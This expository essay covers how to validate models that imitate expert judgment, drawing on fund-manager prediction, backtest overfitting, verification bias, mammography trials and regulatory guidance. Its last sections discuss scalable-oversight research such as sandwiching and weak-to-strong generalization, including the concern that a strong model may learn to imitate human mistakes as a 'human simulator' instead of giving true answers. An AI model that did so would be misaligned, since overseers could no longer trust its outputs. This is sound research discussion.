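Results for single tasks varied widely. In one study, clinicians estimating patients' IQ from an inkblot test were more accurate than their models by 0.14 to 0.17. In four weather-forecasting tasks, model and forecaster were equally accurate. When students predicted runners' marathon times, the models were more accurate by 0.16 to 0.24. Many tasks had only a few judges, and by Kaufmann and Wittmann's main statistical test, chance could explain all of this variation. But someone with a new task and no outcomes has little basis for predicting whether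 a model will be more or less accurate than the expert.

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) analysed 259 sets of judgments, most from laboratory experiments, and found an average validity of 0.64 for models of the judges and 0.55 for the judges themselves. The models' advantage was smaller when the judges were more experienced and when they had to find or assess the information themselves instead of receiving it as a list of numbers. It also shrank as C rose, as the lens model equation implies. These comparisons mostly use the same cases to fit and evaluate the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a proper test requires new cases.

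A poorly built model can also make the experts look better than they are. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 large companies would go bankrupt. In the original analysis, the models beat the officers only 23% of the time. Some of the financial figures were extremely skewed, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, the models beat the officers 72% of the time.

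### Misconceptions the judges share

Modelling an expert removes the expert's random errors but keeps the systematic ones. Averaging several experts does not help if they all make the same systematic error. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing, who warned that if judges share a misconception about the value of some information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly.

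In one of the earliest studies of this kind, published in 1917 and described by Armstrong, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched the ratings closely. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. The ratings alone would not have revealed this error.

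Armstrong's review also covers a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no relation to actual assaults (−0.03). A formula fitted to their predictions would have consistently counted suspiciousness as a sign of danger.

A model that consistently applies an expert's bad rule can predict worse than the expert, who applies it erratically. In a study of 26,197 Israeli conscripts, 116 interviewers rated the men's chances of success in the army, and the researchers later checked for desertion, imprisonment and other disciplinary trouble. The interviewers' ratings correlated 0.230 with this outcome, and the models' ratings 0.216. Armstrong attributes this to the interviewers favouring independent men, although independence gives no reason to expect good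 discipline. The reference standard may be partly at fault, because it covered only disciplinary trouble and the interviewers had been asked about success in general.

### Predicting what fund managers will do

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, tried to imitate experts whose results are public. They collected the holdings of 1,706 actively managed US share funds from 1990 to 2023. For each holding, they used a model to predict whether the manager would buy more, sell some or hold during the next quarter. They counted a change of less than 1% in the number of shares as holding.

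The model was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. Its inputs included the fund's past trades, its size and recent returns, money flowing in or out, features of each company, the behaviour of similar funds, and interest rates. The researchers trained it on 20 quarters and tested it on the next eight, then moved this seven-year window forward by a quarter and repeated the process.

The model predicted 71% of the managers' decisions on average. A simple rule that always predicted a manager's most common action from the training period got 52% right, so the model made about 40% fewer errors. The model's accuracy was below 50% for 11% of managers, compared with 44% under the simple rule.

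Cohen and colleagues then compared returns where the model had predicted well and where it had predicted badly.

| What they compared | Hard to predict | Easy to predict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds: return over four quarters, relative to similar funds | +0.36% | −0.42% | 0.79 points |
| Holdings within a fund: annual return | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 points |
| Stocks across all funds: annual return | 8.71% | 4.47% | 4.24 points |

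The first row compares the least predictable fifth of funds with the most predictable fifth. The second compares holdings the model got wrong with those it got right. The third compares the top and bottom fifths of stocks, ranked by how often the model correctly predicted what the funds holding them would do. The gap between those fifths is 424 basis points (4.24 percentage points) a year.

Cohen and colleagues interpret predictable trades as routine work that software could do cheaply, and unpredictable ones as a sign of judgment. Managers with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict, which fits this interpretation because they have more reason to make an effort. The relationship between predictability and returns remained after controlling for active share, a measure of how far a fund's holdings differ from its benchmark index. But predictability is a poor guide to any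 one manager's performance, because by itself it explained only about 0.5% of the variation in funds' returns.

### Other reasons for the higher returns

Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, was "not yet convinced" that unpredictable trades reflect greater effort, and suggested other explanations, including investor flows. When investors withdraw money, a manager may have to sell shares regardless of their merits, and earlier research had linked volatile flows to lower returns. If forced trades are also easier to predict, predictable funds would do worse even if their managers were no less skilled.

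The published estimates do not settle this. Cohen and colleagues found that larger inflows went with less predictable trading, but Reuter could not make sense of the size of the effect. Multiplying the estimate by a typical variation in flows gives a change of about −492 in predictability, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

The kinds of shares a fund holds could also explain part of the difference. A fund that drifts from its official style will trade differently from similar funds, and its returns may be higher because it owns different shares. Trading was easier to predict in mature companies with large payouts and harder in research-heavy companies, so sorting by predictability partly sorts by type of company. Reuter suggested comparing returns adjusted for such differences. The February 2026 version of the paper adjusted only for common risk factors, which left a gap of about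 0.8 points between funds and 3.6 to 4.4 points between stocks.

Some funds may also be predictable because their managers seldom trade, so a model that always answers "hold" will usually be right about them. Reuter relays this concern from ChatGPT, which he asked to critique the paper. Funds that traded more were less predictable, so part of the comparison may be between active and inactive funds.

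The returns on individual holdings are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because the comparison doesn't account for whether the manager bought or sold. If a manager unexpectedly sells half of a holding and the share price then rises 10%, the sale was a mistake, but the stock's gain still raises the average return of the hard-to-predict group. Comparing whole funds avoids this problem, since a bad sale lowers the fund's return. But the difference between whole funds is the smallest of the three, and a pattern in past returns can arise by luck if researchers have tried many ways of sorting funds.

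Goldberg compared the model's accuracy with the expert's on the same patients. The equivalent for fund managers would be to run a portfolio on the model's predicted trades and compare its returns with the fund's. Cohen and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they could not make it from predicted directions alone, because a portfolio also depends on how much to trade and when. Reuter illustrates the difference between prediction and replication by joking that he can predict Lauren Cohen's presentation style and publishing success but cannot replicate either.

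### Noise and missing knowledge

In both studies, the model reproduces part of the expert's judgment and misses the rest. The missed part was mostly noise for the psychologists, but for the fund managers it may include the decisions that investors pay for.

One likely reason for the difference is the information available to the experts. The psychologists saw only the 11 scores that their models also used, so anything a model missed had to be noise or a pattern among those scores. A fund manager can read a contract, meet a company's executives or notice a problem that appears in none of the model's inputs. Meehl called such decisive facts "broken leg" cues. Armstrong's example is a racehorse with a broken leg, which a formula based on the horse's usual characteristics would still rate highly. Markets may also contribute to the difference, because Cohen and colleagues suggest that other investors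 can anticipate a predictable strategy and bid away its profits, whereas a psychiatric diagnosis does not become less accurate when others can predict it.

A model's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show whether it is more accurate than they are. Suppose a model matches the radiologists on 900 of 1,000 X-rays at each of two hospitals, a measured fidelity of 90%. At the first, the disagreements occur mostly because the radiologists are tired, and the model is right on 70 of the 100 disputed X-rays. At the second, the radiologists also look at patients' earlier scans, which the model lacks, and the model is right on only 30. Replacing the radiologists with the model would raise accuracy by four percentage points at the first hospital and lower it by four at the second.

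Asking the experts to judge some cases twice would help a little, by showing how much of the variation in their ratings is noise. Suppose a psychologist's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.70, which means that about 30% of the variation is noise. A model with Rₛ = 0.77 accounts for 59%. The remaining 11% is consistent judgment that the model does not reproduce. It could be insight or a prejudice like the corn judges' preference for long ears, and repeating the ratings would not show which.

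Outcomes would show whether the model or the radiologists judged more accurately, and each hospital would need them only for the 100 X-rays on which the two disagreed. On the other 900, the model and the radiologist gave the same verdict, so both were right or both were wrong. Outcomes for the disputed X-rays alone would not show how many of those 900 shared verdicts were mistakes.

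## Outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

An outcome can show whether a judgment was right without another expert opinion. A hospital can record how its model classifies 10,000 chest X-rays, wait two years, and check which patients have since been diagnosed with lung cancer. If the model classified an X-ray as normal when a tumour was already there, it was wrong, even if every radiologist would have agreed with it. The hospital has to choose the waiting time carefully, because after three months many tumours will not have caused symptoms, and after five years many of the diagnosed tumours will have started growing after the X-ray.

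Delayed ground truth tests validity directly, but a tester can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the tester tries many models, one may do well by luck. Outcomes may exist only for patients whom someone chose to investigate. The model or the patients may also change before the outcomes arrive.

### The best of many tries

Investors can often avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting a trading strategy, which means applying its rules to past prices and calculating what it would have earned. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues note in *The probability of backtest overfitting* that many investment firms use backtests to choose strategies and allocate money. A backtest takes very little computation, so an analyst can try thousands of strategies and keep the best.

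The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck will push its measured ratio above or below that. The standard error of the annual ratio is about 1 / √(number of years), or 0.5 for a four-year backtest.

A single worthless strategy has about a 0.6% chance of scoring at least 2.5 standard errors above zero. But an analyst who tests 100 of them should expect the best one to score about that well. For N independent worthless strategies, the expected best score, in standard errors, is approximately:

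(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For N = 100, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. Over four years, the best of 100 worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.27.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use this lucky score as the benchmark in place of zero:

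DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the best ratio expected from luck, which is the previous formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the tries. The skewness s is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. Z converts the result into a probability, which works like a confidence level that the strategy beats SR₀.

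Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.8 after 48 monthly returns, and the 100 ratios vary about as much as they would by luck alone. Dividing by √12 converts the annual ratio of 1.8 to a monthly 0.52 and the benchmark of 1.27 to 0.37. If returns follow a normal distribution, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 84%, below the usual 95% threshold. Someone who ignored the other 99 tries and compared the strategy with zero would get more than 99.9%. If the strategy usually makes small gains but occasionally loses heavily (s = −1 and k = 7), the deflated Sharpe ratio falls to about 78%.

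The correction works only if the analyst reports every try. An analyst who reported only 10 of the 100 would get 97% instead of 84%. The tries are also hard to count when many of the strategies are variations on one idea, because they are not independent.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues propose a check that requires the returns of every strategy tried but does not require a count. An analyst could cut the price history into eight blocks, pick the strategy that did best on four of them, and see where it ranks on the other four. The analyst would repeat this for each of the 70 ways to choose the four blocks. If the winner falls in the bottom half on the remaining blocks about half the time, picking the winner was no better than picking at random.

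Real strategies do lose some of their apparent value. In 2016, McLean and Pontiff followed up 97 published patterns that had seemed to predict share returns. Returns from these patterns were 26% lower after the original study's data ended and 58% lower after the study was published. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of searching through many patterns, and attribute the further fall to investors trading on the published research.

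When engineers choose the version of an imitation model that scores highest on a test, that score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose they train 100 versions that are each right on 80% of X-rays, and test them on 400 patients with known outcomes. Each version's score has a standard error of two percentage points, so if the versions' errors were independent, the best version would seem to be right on about 85%. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which makes the exaggeration smaller. Testing the chosen version on new patients with known outcomes would give an unbiased estimate.

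### Training data that include the outcome

A backtest also assumes that the strategy uses only what people knew at the time. A large language model violates this assumption if its training text includes later accounts of the events. An analyst who gives a model a company's news from March 2020 and asks it to predict the share price may be testing the model's memory of what happened next instead of its judgment.

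In 2025, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training data ended. Telling the models to ignore later information did not prevent this. Hiding names and dates did not work either, because the models could identify the company and the period from small clues.

The safest test uses only events that happened after the training data end, as Paleka and colleagues did with their forecasting questions. Few such outcomes exist for a recent model. With six months of returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so even a single strategy would need a ratio of about 2.3 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% confidence level.

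Leakage can occur in medicine too. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model for detecting pneumothorax did much worse on patients without a drain, the ones still waiting for a diagnosis.

### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks use models to estimate their possible losses on trades and predict which borrowers will default. For 15 years, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), had the same guidance on validating such models, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. In it, they asked banks to examine a model's design, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

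Backtesting compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes, and the OCC required banks to do it on a period that the developers had not used to build the model. The outcomes must also cover the same length of time as the forecast, so a bank has to test a one-year default forecast against one-year outcomes. The OCC warned that tests on held-out samples "are not substitutes for back-testing". A random held-out sample of loans comes from the same years as the training data, so it cannot show how the model will do in a recession that began after those years.

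A common example is value at risk, a forecast of how large a bank's trading losses could get. If a model implies that losses will exceed $10 million on 1% of days, that should happen on two or three of 250 trading days. Ten such days would be strong evidence against the model, because if it were correct and the days were independent, there would be ten or more only about 0.03% of the time. The OCC also told banks to check whether the bad days come in clusters, since a model could get the yearly total right and still fail in every crisis.

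The 2011 guidance also covered overrides, where a bank employee rejects the model's output. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Checking this for an imitation model would mean comparing outcomes on the cases where a person and the model disagreed, as with the disputed X-rays at the two hospitals.

In April 2026, the agencies replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance still recommends comparing outputs with outcomes, but it lists backtesting as one of several options and drops the warning about held-out samples. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank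 merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

Both versions advise that comparing a model with outcomes helps to evaluate any expert judgment it relies on. This is good advice for imitation models, but the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a bank's LLM judge. The agencies plan to request information about such models, according to KPMG (2026).

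### When doctors test only some patients

A bank eventually learns whether each of its borrowers repaid, but a hospital may never learn whether a patient it did not test was ill. Doctors tend to order definitive tests for patients who already seem ill. Scoring a model only on the tested patients therefore causes verification bias, which can make the model look much better at finding illness than it is.

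Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and doctors test all of those but only 90 of the rest.

| | Patients | Tested | Ill among those tested | Estimated ill in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

Doctors tested only a tenth of the unflagged patients, so the 3 ill patients they found among them represent about 30. The model flagged 80 ill patients, which makes its sensitivity about 80 / 110 = 73%. Counting only the tested patients would overstate it as 80 / 83 = 96%. It would also understate specificity, because the model left 87 of the 107 healthy tested patients unflagged, or 81%, compared with about 870 of 890, or 98%, across all healthy patients.

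The correction assumes that doctors chose the 90 unflagged patients at random. If they chose the ones who looked sickest, probably fewer than 30 of the 900 are ill and the sensitivity is higher than 73%. Even if the choice was random, three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 93%. Without any assumption about the 810 untested patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 96%.

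Verification bias is one consequence of selective labels, and lenders have a more severe version of the problem. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, so it has no outcomes for those it rejects. Two applicants may look identical in the data even though a loan officer rejected one because of something in the interview. A lender could fill the gap by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, at the cost of some bad loans.

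### Bail decisions and heart attacks

Researchers can sometimes deal with the missing outcomes without such an experiment, because different people make different decisions about similar cases. Kleinberg and colleagues used this variation in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared, and judges may have jailed some people for reasons missing from the data, such as their behaviour in the courtroom.

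The researchers relied on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. The model ranks the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges by predicted risk, and the tester treats the 10 riskiest as if they had been jailed too. The tester then compares failures to appear among the remaining 80 with those among the 80 released by the stricter judges. Everyone in the comparison was actually released, so the tester never has to guess what the defendants jailed by the lenient judges would have done.

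By this measure, stricter judges could have prevented as many failures to appear while jailing only about half as many additional defendants. The method cannot show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges would jail. The study's best-known figures are up to 24.7% fewer failures to appear with no more people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more failures to appear. Both depend on such releases, so the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done, using the outcomes of released defendants who looked similar in the data.

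Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions. This model made better decisions than the judges, much as Goldberg's models did better than most of the psychologists, but worse decisions than the model trained on outcomes. Judges may also have had aims besides getting people to court, and neither comparison would account for those aims.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict which patients' tests would find a problem, then compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, and those tests seldom benefited them. Doctors also left many patients with high predicted risk untested. These patients had no test results, so the researchers checked their later medical records and found that many went on to have serious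 heart problems or die.

The doctors might still have had good reasons not to test some high-risk patients, such as a patient being too frail for treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared hospital shifts, since testing rates vary between shifts and patients do not choose when to fall ill. High-risk patients who arrived on shifts with more testing had lower death rates, which suggests that doctors had been leaving out some patients whom testing would have helped. Low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests.

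### A randomised trial of breast screening

Researchers can use chance differences between judges or shifts where they exist, or create the comparison themselves with a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

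The outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. These are useful because they come to light even if both the software and the radiologists called the mammogram normal. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The data ruled out an increase that large but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

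Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is good evidence that radiologists can use the software without missing more cancers. But the trial did not test an imitation model working alone, because radiologists still read every mammogram and the software had learned partly from images of biopsy-confirmed cancers, not only from radiologists' judgments.

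Interval cancers reveal only the missed cancers that cause symptoms fairly soon, but a more sensitive scan can find others. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that randomly assigned women to have an MRI scan or not. Radiologists had cleared these women's mammograms, but an AI tool had given the mammograms scores in the top 6.9%. The scans found about 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Because women with low scores were not eligible, the trial cannot show how many cancers the AI tool missed.

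### Learning from patients' pain

Sometimes the outcome is already available, but the experts' labels don't include it. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a standard scale. Black patients in the United States tend to report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, which could suggest that the extra pain has causes outside the knee.

In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported from the same kind of X-ray. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. This suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard scale doesn't capture. A model trained to copy the grades could have matched them perfectly and still missed those signs, and a panel of radiologists using the same scale would have confirmed its output.

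Reported pain is also an imperfect reference standard. It varies with mood and medication, and the network left most of the variation in pain between patients unexplained. But it contains information that the radiologists' grades lack, and a hospital can collect it with a questionnaire.

### Early substitutes for late outcomes

MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results appeared about three years later. Testers who cannot wait that long often use a proxy outcome, which they can measure sooner and hope is correlated with the outcome they care about. The 2011 bank guidance recommended "early warning" measures for models with long forecasts, but not as replacements for backtesting.

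MASAI's first proxy was the number of cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later figures as 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading for radiologists. AI therefore helped find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If we take these figures at face value, only about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared between screenings. The others might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm.

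Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Raising detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 would therefore have increased sensitivity from 74% to about 78% even if the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

Running new software on old mammograms is another way to avoid waiting. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women who later developed interval cancers. In 19% of these cases, the mammogram showed at least slight signs of disease in hindsight and the software correctly located the cancer. The interval-cancer rate in MASAI was 12% lower with AI, which is compatible with 19% given the wide confidence interval. But a study of women who all had cancer cannot measure false alarms, and the software would have helped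 these women only if radiologists had acted on its marks.

By the time outcomes arrive, developers may have replaced the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, but the newer version was no better at identifying the ones they had missed.

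A proxy can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs did so, but in a randomised trial published in 1991, patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

Using the model can also change the outcomes that would test it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to have a heart attack, and 30 of them would have one without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 heart attacks. The records then show 10 heart attacks among the 100 flagged patients, so the model seems to have raised 90 false alarms instead of 70. Retraining the model on those records would lower its risk estimates for similar patients.

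### Monitoring a model without outcomes

While a hospital waits for outcomes, it can track the model's inputs and outputs. If the share of X-rays the model flags jumps from 10% to 15% in a month, something has changed, but the hospital can't tell from unlabeled X-rays alone whether the model is wrong more often. A steady flag rate doesn't prove the model is accurate either, because extra false alarms can offset extra misses in the total.

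In a 2024 study, Kore and colleagues tested methods of monitoring a model's inputs for changes, using chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived. They found that the model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed, and that detecting a change depended heavily on the number of X-rays and the type of patient. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to collect labels or outcomes, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts are wrong.

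The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still deciding what monitoring to expect from makers of AI devices. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that many devices have been evaluated mainly through tests on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests are not designed to predict how devices will behave in changing conditions. It asked which measures, data sources and warning signs hospitals and companies already use. Evidence from trials is rare. An analysis of 1,357 AI devices, described in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools.

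RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that some companies want few new requirements and favour the quality systems they already have, including complaint handling. Complaints can reveal a device that crashes or raises obvious false alarms, but they are less likely to reveal a missed cancer, because a patient diagnosed two years later may never learn that software classified the earlier scan as normal.

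In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, a trade it has been reluctant to make in the past. The monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, checks for declining performance, and clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency also plans to finalise its guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI devices during the 2027 fiscal year.

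On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a method for measuring performance over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), but its chief executive gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its system for reporting medical device problems to cover AI. Participating hospitals could make the results much more informative by storing each device's original output and software version and linking them to later diagnoses. Without those links, a clinician reviewing the same image would miss any mistakes that clinicians can't see.

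## Experiments that withhold known answers

A tester who cannot wait for outcomes can use cases with known answers, hide those answers from the people or models making the judgments, and then check how many judgments were right. Suppose a hospital wants to know how its model does on X-rays that radiologists misread. It cannot score the model on those X-rays because it does not know which ones they are, but it can have medical students stand in for the radiologists. The students label some X-rays, engineers train a model on the students' labels, and the hospital compares the model's labels with the radiologists' readings, which neither the students nor the engineers have seen. If the model corrects many of the students' mistakes, a model trained on radiologists' labels may correct some of the radiologists' mistakes too.

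That last step is an analogy, and it could fail because a student may overlook a collapsed lung that the X-ray clearly shows, whereas some of the collapses the Melbourne radiologists missed may not have been visible at all. Most experiments of this kind come from research on how people could oversee AI systems that know more than they do.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed one version in 2021. Researchers call it sandwiching, because the AI system's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts, who can't do the task alone, try to get good answers with the system's help. Experts, who can do the task, take no part until the end, when they grade the answers.

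In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave participants exam questions from MMLU and time-limited questions about long texts from QuALITY, and withheld the known answers. When participants could chat with an unreliable language model, they did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

But a team can beat both of its members without anyone evaluating the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 30% + 70% × 25% = 47.5%. The model is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest, the team scores 30% + 70% × 60% = 72%.

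*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues and found that, on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, but the result gives no evidence that cross-examining the model helped. Copying the model's answers on unfamiliar questions also stops giving people an advantage over the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

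### Training on easy cases

Another approach assumes that people can judge only the easy cases and tests whether a model trained on those can handle the hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues (2024) trained language models on questions as easy as third-grade level and tested them on questions as hard as college level. They compared the results with those of a model that had no training on the task and a model trained on hard questions. Training on easy questions alone closed 70% to 100% of the gap between those two models. When labels for hard questions were expensive or often wrong, training on easy questions could work better than training on hard ones.

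The benefit appeared to shrink when the difference in difficulty was large enough. Some of the hard questions and their answers may also have been in the models' original training text, in which case the models were reproducing memorised answers instead of generalising.

Sun, Yu and colleagues noted in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) that models trained to write solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones. They instead trained models to evaluate solutions to easy problems, then used those evaluators to improve solutions to hard ones. They tested this method on maths problems with five levels of difficulty. With human supervision on only the first three levels, it could beat two standard training methods that had supervision on all five.

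### Weak labels for a strong model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human expert with a small language model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new cases, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then scored the larger model against the correct answers, which they had withheld from it. They hoped the larger model had already learned to do the task in its original training, so that even flawed labels would be enough to bring out that ability.

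Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right on 60% of questions. The strong model is right on 75% after training on the weak model's labels, and on 90% after training on correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50%. A strong model that does no better than the weak one has a PGR of zero.

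Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. When a model at the level of GPT-2 labeled the language tasks for GPT-4, the PGR was typically about 50%. Adding an extra training term raised it to nearly 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this term as reinforcing the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. The results were much poorer for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to training an LLM judge.

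PGR becomes unreliable when the weak model's score is close to the ceiling. If the weak model scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a strong model that scores 89% has a PGR of 50%, but a sampling error of one point in its score could move the PGR to zero or 100%. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers for the test cases, so nobody can calculate it on cases that no one can label. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which would be impossible on such cases. To limit the effect of these repeated checks, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

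They also give two reasons the experiment may be too easy. Large models are trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so they may be able to imitate a human's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. That would make the human simulator from the vault example more likely in practice than in the experiment. The models' original training text also contained human-level answers to tasks like these, but it would contain no answers to a task beyond all experts.

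Later theory suggests when the method should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the strong model's errors depend heavily on the quality of the weak model, and warns that training too long on weak labels leads the strong model to copy the mistakes in those labels. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, the strong model improves on the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree. A tester can measure this disagreement without correct answers, but cannot confirm the assumptions that way.

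AI agents have since begun to do such research, by searching for methods that score well on measures people chose. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when agents start to design the measures too. A flaw in a measure would affect every later study that used it.

### How long a trained judge stays useful

An LLM judge learns from current models' answers but later has to grade answers from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with existing models. They trained judges to compare two answers to an olympiad-style maths problem, only one of which was correct. Both answers came from the same model, so judges could not rely on style differences between models. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both presentation orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

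Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Others learned from those of newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. The table shows the accuracy of the largest judge, Mistral-24B, trained with a combination of two common methods and tested on problems it had not seen.

| Judge | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
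| Before training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, using three methods for each, and conclude that judges trained on older answers do not generalise reliably. All nine judges did worse on newer answers than on older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. But the three models also did worse on the newer answers before any training, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.5 points before training and 3.6 after it, so much of the decline may come from stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot rather than from the judges' outdated training.

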